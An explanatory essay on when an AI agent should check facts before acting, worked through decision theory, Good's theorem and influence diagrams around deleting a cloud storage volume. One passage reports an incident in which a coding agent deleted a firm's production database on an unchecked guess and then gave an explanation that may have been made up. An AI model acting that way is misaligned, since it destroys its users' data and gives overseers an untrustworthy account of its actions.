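# When AI agents should seek new information and when they should rely on what they already believe

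## The two assumptions: information has a value, and beliefs persist

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, running commands, editing files or sending messages with little human direction. It chooses each step based on what it believes about its surroundings, and some of those beliefs will be wrong or out of date. Before each step, it can check, search, ask a person, or act on what it already believes. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists studied this choice long before such programs existed, and their work makes two assumptions. The first is that information has a value, which comes from its effect on decisions. The second is that beliefs persist, meaning that an agent keeps a belief until it has a reason to change it. Any agent that checks some things and takes others for granted relies on both assumptions.

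### The storage volume

Suppose an agent is tidying a company's cloud account and finds a storage volume, a virtual disk that may hold a database or other files. The agent believes nothing uses the volume any more. Deleting the volume is worth +10 if it is unused, since the company stops paying for it, and −100 if it is in use. Leaving it alone is worth 0 either way.

The probability an agent gives to a claim is its credence, and here the agent's credence that the volume is unused is 0.95. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by those credences. For deletion that comes to

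0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5

which beats the 0 for leaving. At a credence of p the sum is 110p − 100, and it turns positive only above 100/110, or about 0.909. So an agent that is 90 per cent sure should keep its hands off. The bar sits that high because the two possible mistakes differ so much in regret, the value lost by a decision compared with the best decision given all the facts: 100 for deleting a volume in use, 10 for leaving an unused one.

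Suppose the agent can read a log that shows whether anything wrote to the volume in the past week. Before reading it, the agent divides its credence over four cases: 0.94 that the volume is unused and the log shows no writes, 0.01 that it is unused but a stray script wrote to it, 0.04 that it is in use and the log shows writes, and 0.01 that it is in use but had a quiet week. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, an agent that learns E replaces each credence with its old credence conditional on E. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives the usual formula, which divides the old credence in the claim and E together by the old credence in E. If the log shows a write, the agent discards the cases in which it shows none and rescales the rest, so its credence that the volume is unused drops to 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. Deletion then has an expected utility of −78. If the log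 shows no write, the credence rises to 0.94/0.95, about 0.989, and deletion looks better than before. The agent's old credences already determine both updates.

Something close to the example happened in April 2026. Raj, in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, relayed the account of Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. A coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the production database. When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, the environment developers use for testing. A language model's explanation of its own past behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it,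 so the agent may have made up the guess afterwards. Still, looking at the volume first would presumably have prevented the mistake.

Railway recovered the data, as Abdelwahab explained on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Its dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there. In terms of the example, the delay changes the payoffs but not the agent's beliefs. If an undo window cuts the loss from a wrong deletion from 100 to 10, deleting is worthwhile at any credence above 0.5.

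### What each assumption claims

The value of information is the expected utility of deciding after learning something, minus the expected utility of deciding now, before subtracting any utility lost in learning it. Suppose a check reveals for certain whether the volume is in use. An agent that runs the check before deciding will delete the volume if it is unused, which has a probability of 0.95, and leave it otherwise, for an expected utility of 9.5. Deciding now has an expected utility of 4.5. The value of the check is therefore 5, so the agent should run it if doing so loses 1 unit of utility and skip it if doing so loses 8.

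On this view, looking for information is an action like any other. In an example from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in the section *The Value of Information and Control*, an agent must decide whether to call the fire department. Checking for smoke lowers its utility by 20 units and has no direct benefit, yet the best plan is to check whenever a report suggests that there may be a fire, because the agent can then base the call on what it sees. According to the same text, information has a value of zero if the best decision is the same whatever the agent would observe. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the idea that information has a value in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. The statistician I. J. Good made it famous with his 1967 theorem that a coherent agent never prefers to ignore free evidence.

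Belief persistence is harder to define because the phrase covers two different things. One concerns the passage of time. Pollock's *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World* describes perception as a form of sampling, in which an agent gets snapshots of small parts of the world at scattered moments and has to infer the rest. Pollock imagines a robot that must read two meters and press one of two buttons, depending on which reading is higher. It can look at only one meter at a time. When it turns to the second, it can no longer see the first, so it has no basis for pressing either button unless it may presume that the first reading hasn't changed. Pollock therefore gives his agents a rule that carries beliefs forward. The presumption weakens over time, and contrary evidence overrides it.

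The other sense concerns what happens to beliefs when new information arrives. *The Logic of Belief Persistence* (Battigalli and Bonanno, 1997) states it for the case where what an agent learns is compatible with what it already believes. The agent must keep all its old beliefs, and it may add only what follows from them together with the new information. Say the agent believes that the volume is unused and that the team has shut down the service that once wrote to it, and then learns that the volume holds 200 gigabytes. Neither belief conflicts with that, so the agent keeps both. Conditionalization has the same structure, because the agent rules out the possibilities that the new information excludes and keeps the others, as it did with the log.

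The rule protects an agent's beliefs as a whole. Battigalli and Bonanno show that a stronger rule, under which an agent keeps each belief until it knows that belief is false, cannot work in general. For example, an agent might believe that volume A is unused and that volume B is unused, then learn that one of them is in use, but not which. It doesn't know that either belief is false, but it can't consistently keep both.

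Adding dates to beliefs separates the two senses. In Battigalli and Bonanno's system, each basic sentence describes the world at a specific time. Their rule lets an agent that believed on Monday "the volume is unused on Monday" still believe it on Friday, if nothing it has learned conflicts with it. To conclude "the volume is unused on Friday", the agent also needs a presumption, like Pollock's, that the world tends to stay as it was. Pollock works through a case in which an object looks red and later looks blue. The agent can believe that the object was red then and is blue now, without deciding that either look was mistaken. The second look defeats only the inference that the object would stay red. Likewise, an agent that finds the volume in use on Friday need not conclude that it was wrong on Monday. Its Monday belief may have been sound and later become stale, meaning that its support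 weakened because the world may have changed.

An agent handles information at two points, solicitation and acceptance. Solicitation is seeking information by checking, searching or asking. Acceptance is changing beliefs in response to information that has arrived, whether or not the agent sought it. Both assumptions apply at both points, so a designer has four questions to answer. Before the agent looks for information, is the answer likely enough to change its decision to be worth getting? How long can the agent act on an old belief before it has to check? Once a message, a search result or an unrequested log entry has arrived, will accepting it lead to better decisions, given how far the agent can trust the source? And how much of what the agent believed before should it keep? If the source is an overseer, a person entitled to instruct, correct or stop the agent, the agent also has the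 option of deference, which means doing what the overseer decides rather than hearing the overseer and then choosing for itself.

### Why certainty makes checking worthless

An agent can't settle these questions separately, because it computes the value of looking for new information from its current credences, most of which it has carried over from earlier.

Take the check that reveals for certain whether the volume is in use. Above the threshold of 0.909, where the agent would otherwise delete, the check is worth

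10p − (110p − 100) = 100 × (1 − p)

or the loss from a wrong deletion times the agent's credence that deletion would be wrong. At 0.95 that is 5, at 0.99 it is 1, at 0.999 it is 0.1. At a credence of 1 it is exactly zero. The agent that is certain expects to find the volume unused and to delete it, with or without the check, so any check that costs anything at all is a waste by its own reckoning. (An undo window works on the other factor. With a loss of 10 in place of 100, the check at 0.95 is worth only 0.5.)

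The formula doesn't include when a belief was formed. A certainty formed this morning and one formed two years ago both give a value of zero, even if three teams have moved their databases in the meantime. Conditionalization can't correct the belief later either. If the agent's credence that the volume is in use is 0, dividing that 0 by its credence in whatever it learns still gives 0. Only information to which it gave zero credence could change the belief, and conditionalization is undefined in that case because it would require dividing by zero.

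The same problem arises in the logic of belief. Battigalli and Bonanno reduce their rule to a single axiom: an agent believes a claim at one date if and only if it believes, at that date, that it will believe the claim at the next. Belief here means a credence of 1, so an agent that believes a claim expects no future observation to change its mind and has no reason to check. Its beliefs are coherent, so comparing them with one another won't reveal the fault. However, the axiom describes an agent whose information is always true, and Battigalli and Bonanno say their condition has no motivation for an agent that forgets. Software that deletes volumes based on month-old notes probably has neither fully accurate information nor perfect memory.

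An agent can also become certain by accident if it records a claim without its credence. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.97 that a volume is unused might write only "volume unused" in its notes. If it later reads the note as fact, the value of checking falls from 3 to 0, though the agent has learned nothing to justify the change. The opposite happens when an agent's confidence falls with time. As its credence drops from 0.99 to 0.95, the value of checking rises from 1 to 5, again without any new information.

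### Why an agent needs both

An agent can't avoid relying on persistence by verifying everything before it acts. Deleting a single volume depends on many beliefs, including which services are attached to it, whether this is the right account, whether a backup exists, and whether the delete command works as documented. Each check takes time, and while the agent makes the last one, the first is getting older. Pollock's robot would turn from one meter to the other forever. The agent also can't simply recheck the beliefs that its last action affected, because it first has to work out which those are. Philosophers call a version of this the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* takes up Daniel Dennett's formulation of the puzzle, which is how a creature with many beliefs can update them when it acts so that they stay "roughly faithful to the world".

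Pollock's deeper argument is that an agent could not learn from scratch which properties are stable. To learn that a property is stable, the agent must examine an object at different times and recognise it as the same object, which it does largely by the object's perceptible properties. It therefore has to presume from the start that most of those properties persist between observations. Experience can refine this presumption by showing that some properties last longer than others or that certain conditions change them, but a designer has to build in some version of it. The argument fits coloured objects better than storage volumes, because the provider assigns each volume an identifier. The agent must still assume that the identifier refers to the same volume as it did yesterday.

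An agent that kept persistence but ignored the value of information would have the opposite problem. It would act promptly, but on outdated beliefs. For example, it might delete the volume on Friday because it was unused on Monday, even though the team attached a new service on Wednesday. Weakening beliefs with age would only partly help, because a belief's age doesn't reflect the stakes. Suppose the agent holds two equally old beliefs, each with a credence of 0.95: that the volume is unused, and that a temporary file, which anyone could recreate in a minute, is unused. Under persistence, the agent treats both beliefs the same way, even though checking the volume is worth 5 and checking the file is worth almost nothing.

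## Calculating what a piece of information is worth

The calculation for a perfect check takes one line, because the agent learns for certain whether the volume is in use. Most checks are less reliable, since logs miss periods of light use, monitoring services lag, and colleagues misremember. Valuing an imperfect check takes a few more steps but uses only expected utility and conditionalization.

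### The procedure

Suppose the agent can query a monitoring service that answers "unused" or "in use" and is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the volume is in use. As before, the agent's credence that the volume is unused is 0.95.

1. List the acts. The agent can delete the volume or leave it.
2. Find the best act now. Deleting has an expected utility of 4.5 and leaving has 0, so the best act is to delete.
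3. List the possible answers, with a credence for each. The answer will be "unused" if the volume is unused and the service is right (0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855), or if the volume is in use and the service is wrong (0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005). Together that makes 0.86, which leaves 0.14 for "in use".
4. Update on each answer. After "unused", the credence that the volume is unused rises to 0.855/0.86, or 0.994. After "in use", it falls to 0.095/0.14, or 0.679.
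5. Find the best act after each answer. At 0.994, deleting has an expected utility of 9.36. At 0.679 it would have −25.4, so the agent leaves the volume alone, for 0.
6. Average over the answers: 0.86 × 9.36 + 0.14 × 0 = 8.05.
7. Subtract the expected utility of deciding now: 8.05 − 4.5 = 3.55.
8. Compare the result with the cost. The agent should query the service if doing so loses less than 3.55.

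The same steps give the earlier value of 5 for the perfect check. If each check costs 4, the agent should run the perfect one and skip the monitoring service. For an agent built on a language model, getting the credences and payoffs is harder than doing the arithmetic.

After the answer "in use", the agent still thinks the volume is probably unused, with a credence of 68 per cent, but it leaves the volume alone because deletion requires 90.9 per cent. A check only needs to be able to move the agent's credence across that threshold to have value. A service that was right 60 per cent of the time could not do this. Even after "in use", the agent's credence would be about 92.7 per cent and it would still delete the volume, so the service would be worth 0, although its answers are evidence. The service starts to have value at an accuracy of about 65.5 per cent.

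The kind of error matters as well as the rate. The log from the earlier example is right in 98 per cent of cases. An agent that deletes the volume only when the log shows no writes can expect 0.94 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.4, so the log is worth 3.9. A service that was right 98 per cent of the time whether or not the volume was in use would be worth 4.71. The log is worth less because it misses one in five of the volumes that are in use, and deleting one of those loses 100.

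The choice of which acts to list can change the result. Suppose the agent could also detach the volume for a week and delete it if nobody complains, which is worth 7 if the volume is unused and −5 if it is in use. Detaching has an expected utility of 6.4, which is higher than that of deleting now, so the value of the perfect check falls from 5 to 3.1.

An extra option can also make information more valuable. *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) includes the case of Joe, who is thinking of buying a used car that may be a lemon. Knowing for certain whether it is one is worth $20 to him at first, and $28 once he can also buy a guarantee, because he can use the knowledge to decide whether he needs the guarantee. After he has paid a mechanic to test two of the car's systems, but before he hears the results, the value drops to $10.13, because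 the tests will give him part of the same information.

### Perfect information as an upper limit

No check on the volume can be worth more than 5, because no check can do better than reveal the truth. The agent can therefore reject any check that costs 8 without working out how reliable it is. Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who helped found decision analysis, made this shortcut part of the field's practice in the 1960s. He asked what a decision-maker would pay a clairvoyant to reveal an unknown quantity, and used the answer as a ceiling on the price of any real study, test or expert. In a paper reprinted by Howard and Matheson, he compares the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine against which engineers measure real ones.

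*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* applies the same limit to its fire example. The agent learns about the fire alarm only by seeing people leave the building, and is considering a relay that would let it hear the alarm directly. Perfect information about the alarm would raise the value of the agent's best plan from −22.6 to −6.3, a gain of 16.3. The relay costs 20 units, so the agent shouldn't install it, however well it works.

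### Why free information never lowers expected utility

In the volume example, every check had a value of zero or more. Good's theorem makes this general. Suppose an agent will learn which one of a set of mutually exclusive answers is true, will update by conditionalization, and will then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose also that getting the answer costs nothing and changes neither the facts that matter nor the acts available. Then the expected utility of deciding after the answer is at least as high as that of deciding now. (Each of these conditions can fail, and some rational agents do turn down free information as a result.)

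The proof is easiest to see if one splits the expected utility of each act according to the answer. For the monitoring service, the split looks like this:

| Act | Answer "unused" | Answer "in use" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.855 × 10 − 0.005 × 100 = 8.05 | 0.095 × 10 − 0.045 × 100 = −3.55 | 4.5 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that decides now has to pick one row and take its total, so it picks "delete" and gets 4.5. An agent that waits for the answer can pick the better entry in each column, deleting in the first and leaving the volume alone in the second, which gets it 8.05. The service is worth the difference, 3.55.

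In general, let g(a, e) be the entry for act a and answer e:

g(a, e) = Σ P(s and e) × U(a, s), summed over the possible states s

Here P is the agent's credence and U(a, s) is the utility of act a in state s. The entry equals the expected utility of a after learning e, multiplied by the credence in e. That multiplier is the same for every act in the column, so the act with the largest entry is the one the agent would choose after updating. The two quantities to compare are therefore

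deciding now: the largest row total, max over a of Σ g(a, e)

deciding after the answer: the sum of the column maxima, Σ max over a of g(a, e)

Let a* be the best act now. The largest entry in each column is at least g(a*, e), because g(a*, e) is in that column. Adding these inequalities across the columns gives the theorem.

The proof also shows when the gain is strictly positive. According to Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, the agent must have some positive credence that it will get an answer after which the act it would have chosen is no longer among the best. An answer that only makes another act equally good isn't enough. Torsell describes the gain as strict unless the same set of acts is best after every answer, which is slightly too broad. If the monitoring service's accuracy were exactly 19/29, the threshold of about 65.5 per cent,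 deleting and leaving would be equally good after "in use", while only deleting would be best after "unused". The sets of best acts differ, but the service is worth nothing because the agent loses nothing by deleting in both cases.

Pettigrew also gives an argument without symbols. Whichever answer the agent gets, it will then think its new choice is at least as good as the one it would otherwise have made. It can see this in advance, so it should prefer to learn. This inference, from what the agent will think after any answer to what it should prefer now, is an instance of the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made an axiom of his decision theory.

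Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* shows the same result with a graph of the expected utility of the agent's best act against its credence. For the volume, the line is flat at 0 up to a credence of 0.909, where leaving is best, and then climbs to 10 at a credence of 1. After a check, the agent's credence could take any of several values, which average to its present credence. The expected utility of deciding after the check is the average of the line's heights at those values. Because the line only bends upwards, that average can't be lower than the line's height at the present credence. If all the possible later credences lie on the same straight stretch, the average equals that height and the check is worth nothing. This happens with the service that is right 60 per cent of the time, since both its answers leave the credence above 0.909.

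The theorem concerns expected utility, so true information can still leave the agent worse off on a given occasion. In an example of Pettigrew's, the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors is worth 8 in any weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Staying in therefore has the higher expected utility, by 8 to 7. If you learn that it isn't raining, going out becomes better, by 10 to 8, but if it is windy you get 6 where you would have got 8. It is still worth finding out whether it is raining. Two times in three you will go out with an expected utility of 10, and otherwise you will stay in for 8, which averages 9.33, compared with 8 if you don't find out. Similarly, the agent with the monitoring service accepts a 9.5 per cent risk that a false alarm will stop it from deleting an unused volume, in exchange for avoiding most of the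 wrong deletions.

### Where the theorem came from

Philosophers reached the theorem through a puzzle about evidence. In 1957 A. J. Ayer challenged the view that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and some body of evidence. If a horse has one probability of winning given who its jockey is, and another given the jockey and everything else a bettor knows, then on this view both probabilities are correct. Ayer asked why the bettor should use the second. Good offered his theorem as the answer. He extended the point to evidence the agent already has by treating that evidence as a record. Consulting the record counts as making an observation, so the agent should do it if it takes almost no effort. By that reasoning, a software agent should look through its own notes before it deletes anything.

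Hosiasson had made much the same argument in her 1931 paper. She imagined a long series of bets on the same kind of event, with the same gambles on offer each time. Torsell's example is a bag of coins that come up heads 50 per cent of the time on average, 80 per cent for red coins and 30 per cent for blue. A bettor who can't see the colours has to choose the same gamble every time, but someone who sees them can choose one gamble for red coins and another for blue, and so expects to win at least as much overall. This is the step from rows to columns in the proof above. Hosiasson's setting was narrower than Good's, and she made an assumption about how often each description of the event would apply, which Torsell thinks her argument didn't need.

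The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a version in the 1920s, but it was published only decades after his death, as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990). His agent can adjust its acts continuously, so any shift in credence changes the best act a little. The graph of its expected utility against its credence therefore curves everywhere, and every relevant piece of information has some value. In the storage volume example, the agent has only two options, which is why weak evidence can be worth nothing.

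Savage proved the result again in 1954, within the decision theory that Good later used. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended it to evidence that makes a claim more probable without making it certain, such as a glimpse of an object in poor light. To explain why anyone should prefer more evidence, philosophers only needed to show that its value is never negative. Howard and other decision analysts needed to calculate how large the value was, because their clients had to decide how much to spend on tests and surveys.

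### Value and uncertainty

An answer can remove a lot of uncertainty and still be worth nothing if it wouldn't change what the agent does. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities and three bits is the uncertainty between eight. Suppose eight teams use the company's cloud account, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to have created the volume. Learning which team it was removes three bits. But if all the teams abandon their volumes at the same rate, the agent's credence stays at 0.95 whatever the answer, and it deletes the volume anyway. The team's name would still be worth nothing if the rates differed somewhat, as long as no name took the credence below 0.909.

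The perfect check is worth 5, but it removes only about 0.29 bits of uncertainty because the agent was already fairly sure of the answer. An agent that always chose the question that removed the most uncertainty would ask about the team first.

The name can be valuable if the agent has different credences. Suppose the whole 5 per cent risk comes from one team, so the volume has a 40 per cent chance of being in use if that team created it and no chance otherwise. The agent will then leave the volume alone if it learns that this team created it, and delete it otherwise. Its expected utility is 7/8 × 10 = 8.75, so the name is now worth 4.25, even though learning it still removes three bits of uncertainty about who created the volume.

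Howard found a similar gap in a bidding problem, in a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson reprint. A company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost of doing the work could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost in advance would add 1/96, while knowing the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling the expected profit. The range of rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much. A company that knows that bid can decide whether to win the contract and can win it at the highest possible price, whereas knowing its own cost only helps it avoid bids that would lose money.

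The two measures agree when an answer removes no uncertainty about anything that affects the payoffs. Such an answer can't change the best act, so its value is zero. A designer can therefore use information gain to discard useless questions, but not to rank the rest.

A defender of information gain might object that accurate beliefs are worth having for their own sake. Pettigrew discusses the philosopher Graham Oddie's theorem that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of one's credences, and often raises it. By that standard, finding out which team made the volume does have value. It may also have practical value if the agent will later need to know whom to ask about it. A calculated value of zero means only that the information has no value for the decisions included in the calculation.

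### Looking more than one question ahead

An agent with several questions could calculate the value of each, ask the one worth the most after costs, update its beliefs, and repeat until no question is worth its cost. This method, called one-step lookahead, can fail completely.

Suppose someone has tossed two fair coins and hidden the results. An agent can accept a bet worth +1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't, or decline and get 0. Accepting now has an expected utility of 0. If the agent sees one coin, the other is still equally likely to match or not, so the bet is still worth 0 and the look gained nothing. If the agent sees both coins, it accepts when they match, which happens half the time, and declines otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.5. If each look reduces utility by 0.1, seeing both coins is still worth 0.3. But an agent that plans only one step ahead never looks, because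 the first look by itself would gain nothing and lose 0.1.

The same problem can arise with storage volumes. Suppose the volume carries a project code, and a separate register lists the codes still in use, which are always 5 per cent of all codes. Neither the code nor the register alone shows whether this volume's code is in use, so the agent's credence stays at 0.95 if it checks only one. Together they settle the question and are worth 5.

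A less artificial case comes from a 1981 paper in Howard and Matheson's collection. A regulator must permit, restrict or ban a chemical that may cause cancer, and can test how carcinogenic it is, measure people's exposure to it, or both. The exposure test alone is worth nothing, because restricting the chemical is the best decision whatever the result. The carcinogenicity test alone is worth $0.24 million, and the two together are worth $0.46 million. If the carcinogenicity test cost $0.3 million and the exposure test $0.1 million, neither would be worth buying alone, but buying both would leave the regulator $0.06 million better off.

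The values of different pieces of information can also overlap. In the same problem, perfect knowledge of the chemical's carcinogenicity is worth $1.1 million and perfect knowledge of exposure is worth $0.4 million, but having both is worth $1.38 million, less than the $1.5 million sum. Adding the separate values of several questions may overstate or understate the value of answering them all.

An agent can avoid these errors by planning what to ask first, what to ask next after each possible answer, and when to stop and act. It finds the best plan by working backwards from the best act at the end of every possible sequence of answers, to the best last question given those acts, and so on back to the start. In the coin example, the agent finds that a second look is worth 0.5 once it has seen one coin, which justifies taking the first look.

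A plan can also skip questions that an earlier answer has made pointless. Suppose the agent has two monitoring services, each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. If the first returns "unused", querying the second is worth nothing, because even if it returned "in use", the credence would only fall back to 0.95 and the agent would still delete. If the first returns "in use", querying the second is worth about 2.9, because a result of "unused" would raise the credence back to 0.95 and make deletion worthwhile again. If each query costs 1, querying both from the start is worth 1.96 after costs, querying only the first is worth 2.55, and querying the second only if the first returns "in use" is worth 2.82. One-step lookahead would also lead to this last plan, since the first query is worth its cost by itself. Similarly, if the used-car buyer finds a defect in the transmission,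 he should stop testing, because he would buy the car with the guarantee whatever a test of the differential showed.

Full planning takes a lot of computation. With 20 yes-or-no questions, each may be unasked, answered "yes" or answered "no", so a full plan has to cover 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, situations. One-step lookahead starts with 20 calculations. Full planning also needs credences about how the answers depend on one another, such as whether the two services draw on the same data and so make the same mistakes. Free-text questions to a person are even harder to plan for, because the agent can't list all the possible replies. Looking two questions ahead solves the coin problem, but it fails for a bet on whether three coins show an odd number of heads.

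### Influence diagrams

An agent can save some of this work by drawing the problem before putting any numbers in. Howard and Matheson developed the influence diagram for this purpose, with circles for uncertain quantities and squares for decisions. An arrow from one item to a circle means that the item may affect that quantity's probabilities, and an arrow to a square means that the agent will know the item when it makes that decision. To find the value of information about a quantity, the agent adds an arrow from it to the decision, solves the problem again, and compares the results. When Howard and Matheson added an arrow from the chemical's carcinogenicity to the regulator's decision, the expected cost fell from $2.2 million to $1.1 million.

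The arrows alone can show that some observations are worthless. In a diagram of the storage volume, whether the volume is in use affects both the log and the payoff, and the decision to delete also affects the payoff. An agent that already knows whether the volume is in use gains nothing from the log, because the log is connected to the payoff only through that fact. If no arrows connect the team that created the volume to anything else, learning the team's name has no value for this decision.

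Some observations matter only in combination, which the diagram also shows. A stray script sometimes writes to the volume, so the log depends both on the script and on whether the volume is in use. The script's schedule alone is not evidence about whether the volume is in use. But if the agent reads the log and finds a write, the schedule becomes relevant, because the script may explain the write. In the diagram, the arrows from the script and from the volume's use meet at the log. A route through such a meeting point carries no information until the agent observes the point itself or something downstream of it.

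These rules for open and closed routes are known as d-separation. Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000) used them in a procedure that removes the arrow from an observation to a decision if the observation has no open route to the payoffs the decision can affect, given what else the agent knows when it decides. Removing one arrow can close the last route for another, so the procedure repeats until nothing changes. They proved that every observation it removes has zero value. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved that, in problems with several decisions, every remaining observation of an uncertain quantity would be valuable under some probabilities and payoffs, so no test based only on the arrows could rule out more.

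Their proof covers problems in which the agent can always work out its best rule for a later decision without knowing what rules it followed in earlier ones. Agents that remember everything they have seen and done meet this condition, as do some that forget. The result doesn't extend to an agent's memory of its own past choices. Van Merwijk and colleagues give a case in which such a memory passes the test but can never have value, because the agent could have fixed the earlier choice in advance.

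The test shows which observations could have value, but the agent still has to calculate which of them do. The creator's name passes if the diagram has an arrow from the team to whether the volume is in use, even when the agent would stay above its threshold whichever team was named. Each of the two coins also rightly passes, although one-step lookahead would value each at zero. The test therefore reduces the number of questions an agent has to plan over without discarding those that have value only in combination.

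The test can go wrong when the diagram is missing an arrow. As Howard and Matheson point out, an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another, so adding one never makes the diagram false. Leaving one out rules out that dependence. If a designer leaves out the arrow from team to use, and one team does keep old volumes running, the test will discard the question that would have saved that team's data.

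## When a rational agent may turn down free information

Good's theorem applies only to checks that don't change the payoffs or the available acts. It also assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalize on the answer and then choose the act with the highest expected utility, that it has a precise credence in every relevant claim, and that it can tell which answer it got. The decision to look must not be evidence about the facts or change what anyone else does. Sometimes an assumption fails because the check had a downside the designer overlooked, but in other cases the check really is free and a rational agent will still refuse it.

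### Looking can change the payoffs or the options

Skyrms takes an example from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed. When Abbott asks if he's sure it's dry, Costello says he lit it a little while ago to check. An agent would make the same mistake if it tested a single-use recovery code by entering it, because the test would show that the code worked but also use it up.

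Knowledge can also lower the value of an outcome directly. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, imagine someone choosing between reading *Murder on the Orient Express* and going for a walk when someone else offers to reveal the murderer. Say the novel is worth 10 with the suspense and 2 without it, and the walk is worth 6. Learning who the murderer is lowers the value of the best option from 10 to 6. Bradley and Steele reply on Good's behalf that the offer isn't free, because reading a spoiled novel is a different outcome from reading an unspoiled one.

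Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, counts a similar case as a real counterexample because the usual way of setting up the problem makes the offer look free. The reader's enjoyment depends on not knowing who the murderer is, and anyone who learns the answer also learns that they know it. The answer seems not to affect the payoffs because the enjoyment doesn't depend on which character is guilty. Both sides agree that the reader should refuse. A designer can avoid the dispute by including what the agent knows in the description of each outcome, so that the loss of 4 appears in the calculation.

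Delay is another drawback that is easy to miss. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and always put off its decision. If it accepted every piece because free information can't hurt, it would never act. The theorem compares deciding now with looking and then deciding, so it doesn't support looking forever.

### An agent may doubt its own updating

To estimate the value of a check, an agent has to predict what it will do with the answer. The proof of Good's theorem assumes the agent is certain it will respond rationally. Skyrms gives two cases where this assumption fails. A prisoner expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him conditionalize on the opposite of whatever he observes. A compulsive loser updates correctly and then picks the worst act available. Both may do better to choose before they learn anything, if they can foresee how they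 will respond.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that much milder doubts have the same effect. Ann knows that a fair coin will be tossed twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. Either bet has an expected value of −$0.50, so she should decline. Suppose she can see the first toss for free before she chooses. If she conditionalizes, she will still decline, because the tosses are independent. But she gives some credence, ε, to committing the gambler's fallacy, in which case she will become 90 per cent confident that the second toss will differ from the first, and she will bet. Looking therefore has an expected value of −ε/2 dollars, so she should refuse. This holds even if she would in fact have avoided the fallacy, as long as she isn't certain of that beforehand.

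The same thing can happen with the storage volume. A monitoring service that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth 0, because the agent should delete the volume whatever the service answers. Suppose the agent gives credence ε to the possibility that it would overreact to the answer "in use" and leave the volume alone. That answer has a probability of 0.41, and deleting the volume would still be worth 1.95 after it, so the free query is worth −0.8ε.

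An agent may even have to refuse information that would help it if used properly. In another of Neth's cases, the coin has an unknown bias, and seeing heads on the first toss should raise Ann's credence in heads on the second from 1/2 to 2/3. She can decline to bet, bet $1 at even odds, or take a riskier bet that pays $2 if she is right and loses $10 if she is wrong. If she conditionalizes, she will take the even bet, which is worth a third of a dollar. If she overreacts and becomes 95 per cent confident, she will take the riskier bet, which is worth −$2 by her current estimate. (Neth sets her confidence at 90 per cent, but the two bets tie there.) If ε is her probability that she will overreact, looking at the first toss is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative when ε is more than 1/7.

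Neth also proves two general results for agents whose updating errors are unrelated to which act is actually best. An agent's doubt about whether it will update correctly can never make information more valuable to it. And if the agent has any such doubt, there is some set of options for which it should refuse free information.

Neth argues that a rational agent shouldn't be certain that it will conditionalize, because this is an empirical claim about its future, which a stroke or a drug could make false. An agent that was certain of it would stay certain even after learning that it had taken such a drug. Neth adds that AI agents can malfunction too. This matters for an argument that such agents will defer to people, which assumes that information never has negative value. Such doubt about conditionalizing explains some common practices. Teachers mark essays without seeing the names because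 they might give too much weight to a student's earlier grade, and a patient may skip a blood test because a random fluctuation could lead to unnecessary treatment.

Refusing information is only one remedy. If Ann could commit in advance to declining whatever she saw, looking would do her no harm. A designer can sometimes make this commitment for an agent by putting the update and the threshold for deletion in ordinary code that runs after the check. Without some such safeguard, the agent may be better off not looking.

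### Agents that are sensitive to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, unlike expected utility theory, lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts with the value of an act's worst possible outcome, then adds the value of each successive improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. With the function r(p) = p², for example, a 50 per cent chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's value.

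Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, uses that function to show how such an agent can refuse free evidence. There are three possible states and two bets:

| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bet B | −1 | 4 | 0 |

Before any test, the risk-weighted values are

Bet A: 0 + 1 × (1/2)² + 1 × (1/6)² = 0.28

Bet B: −1 + 1 × (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)² = 0.14

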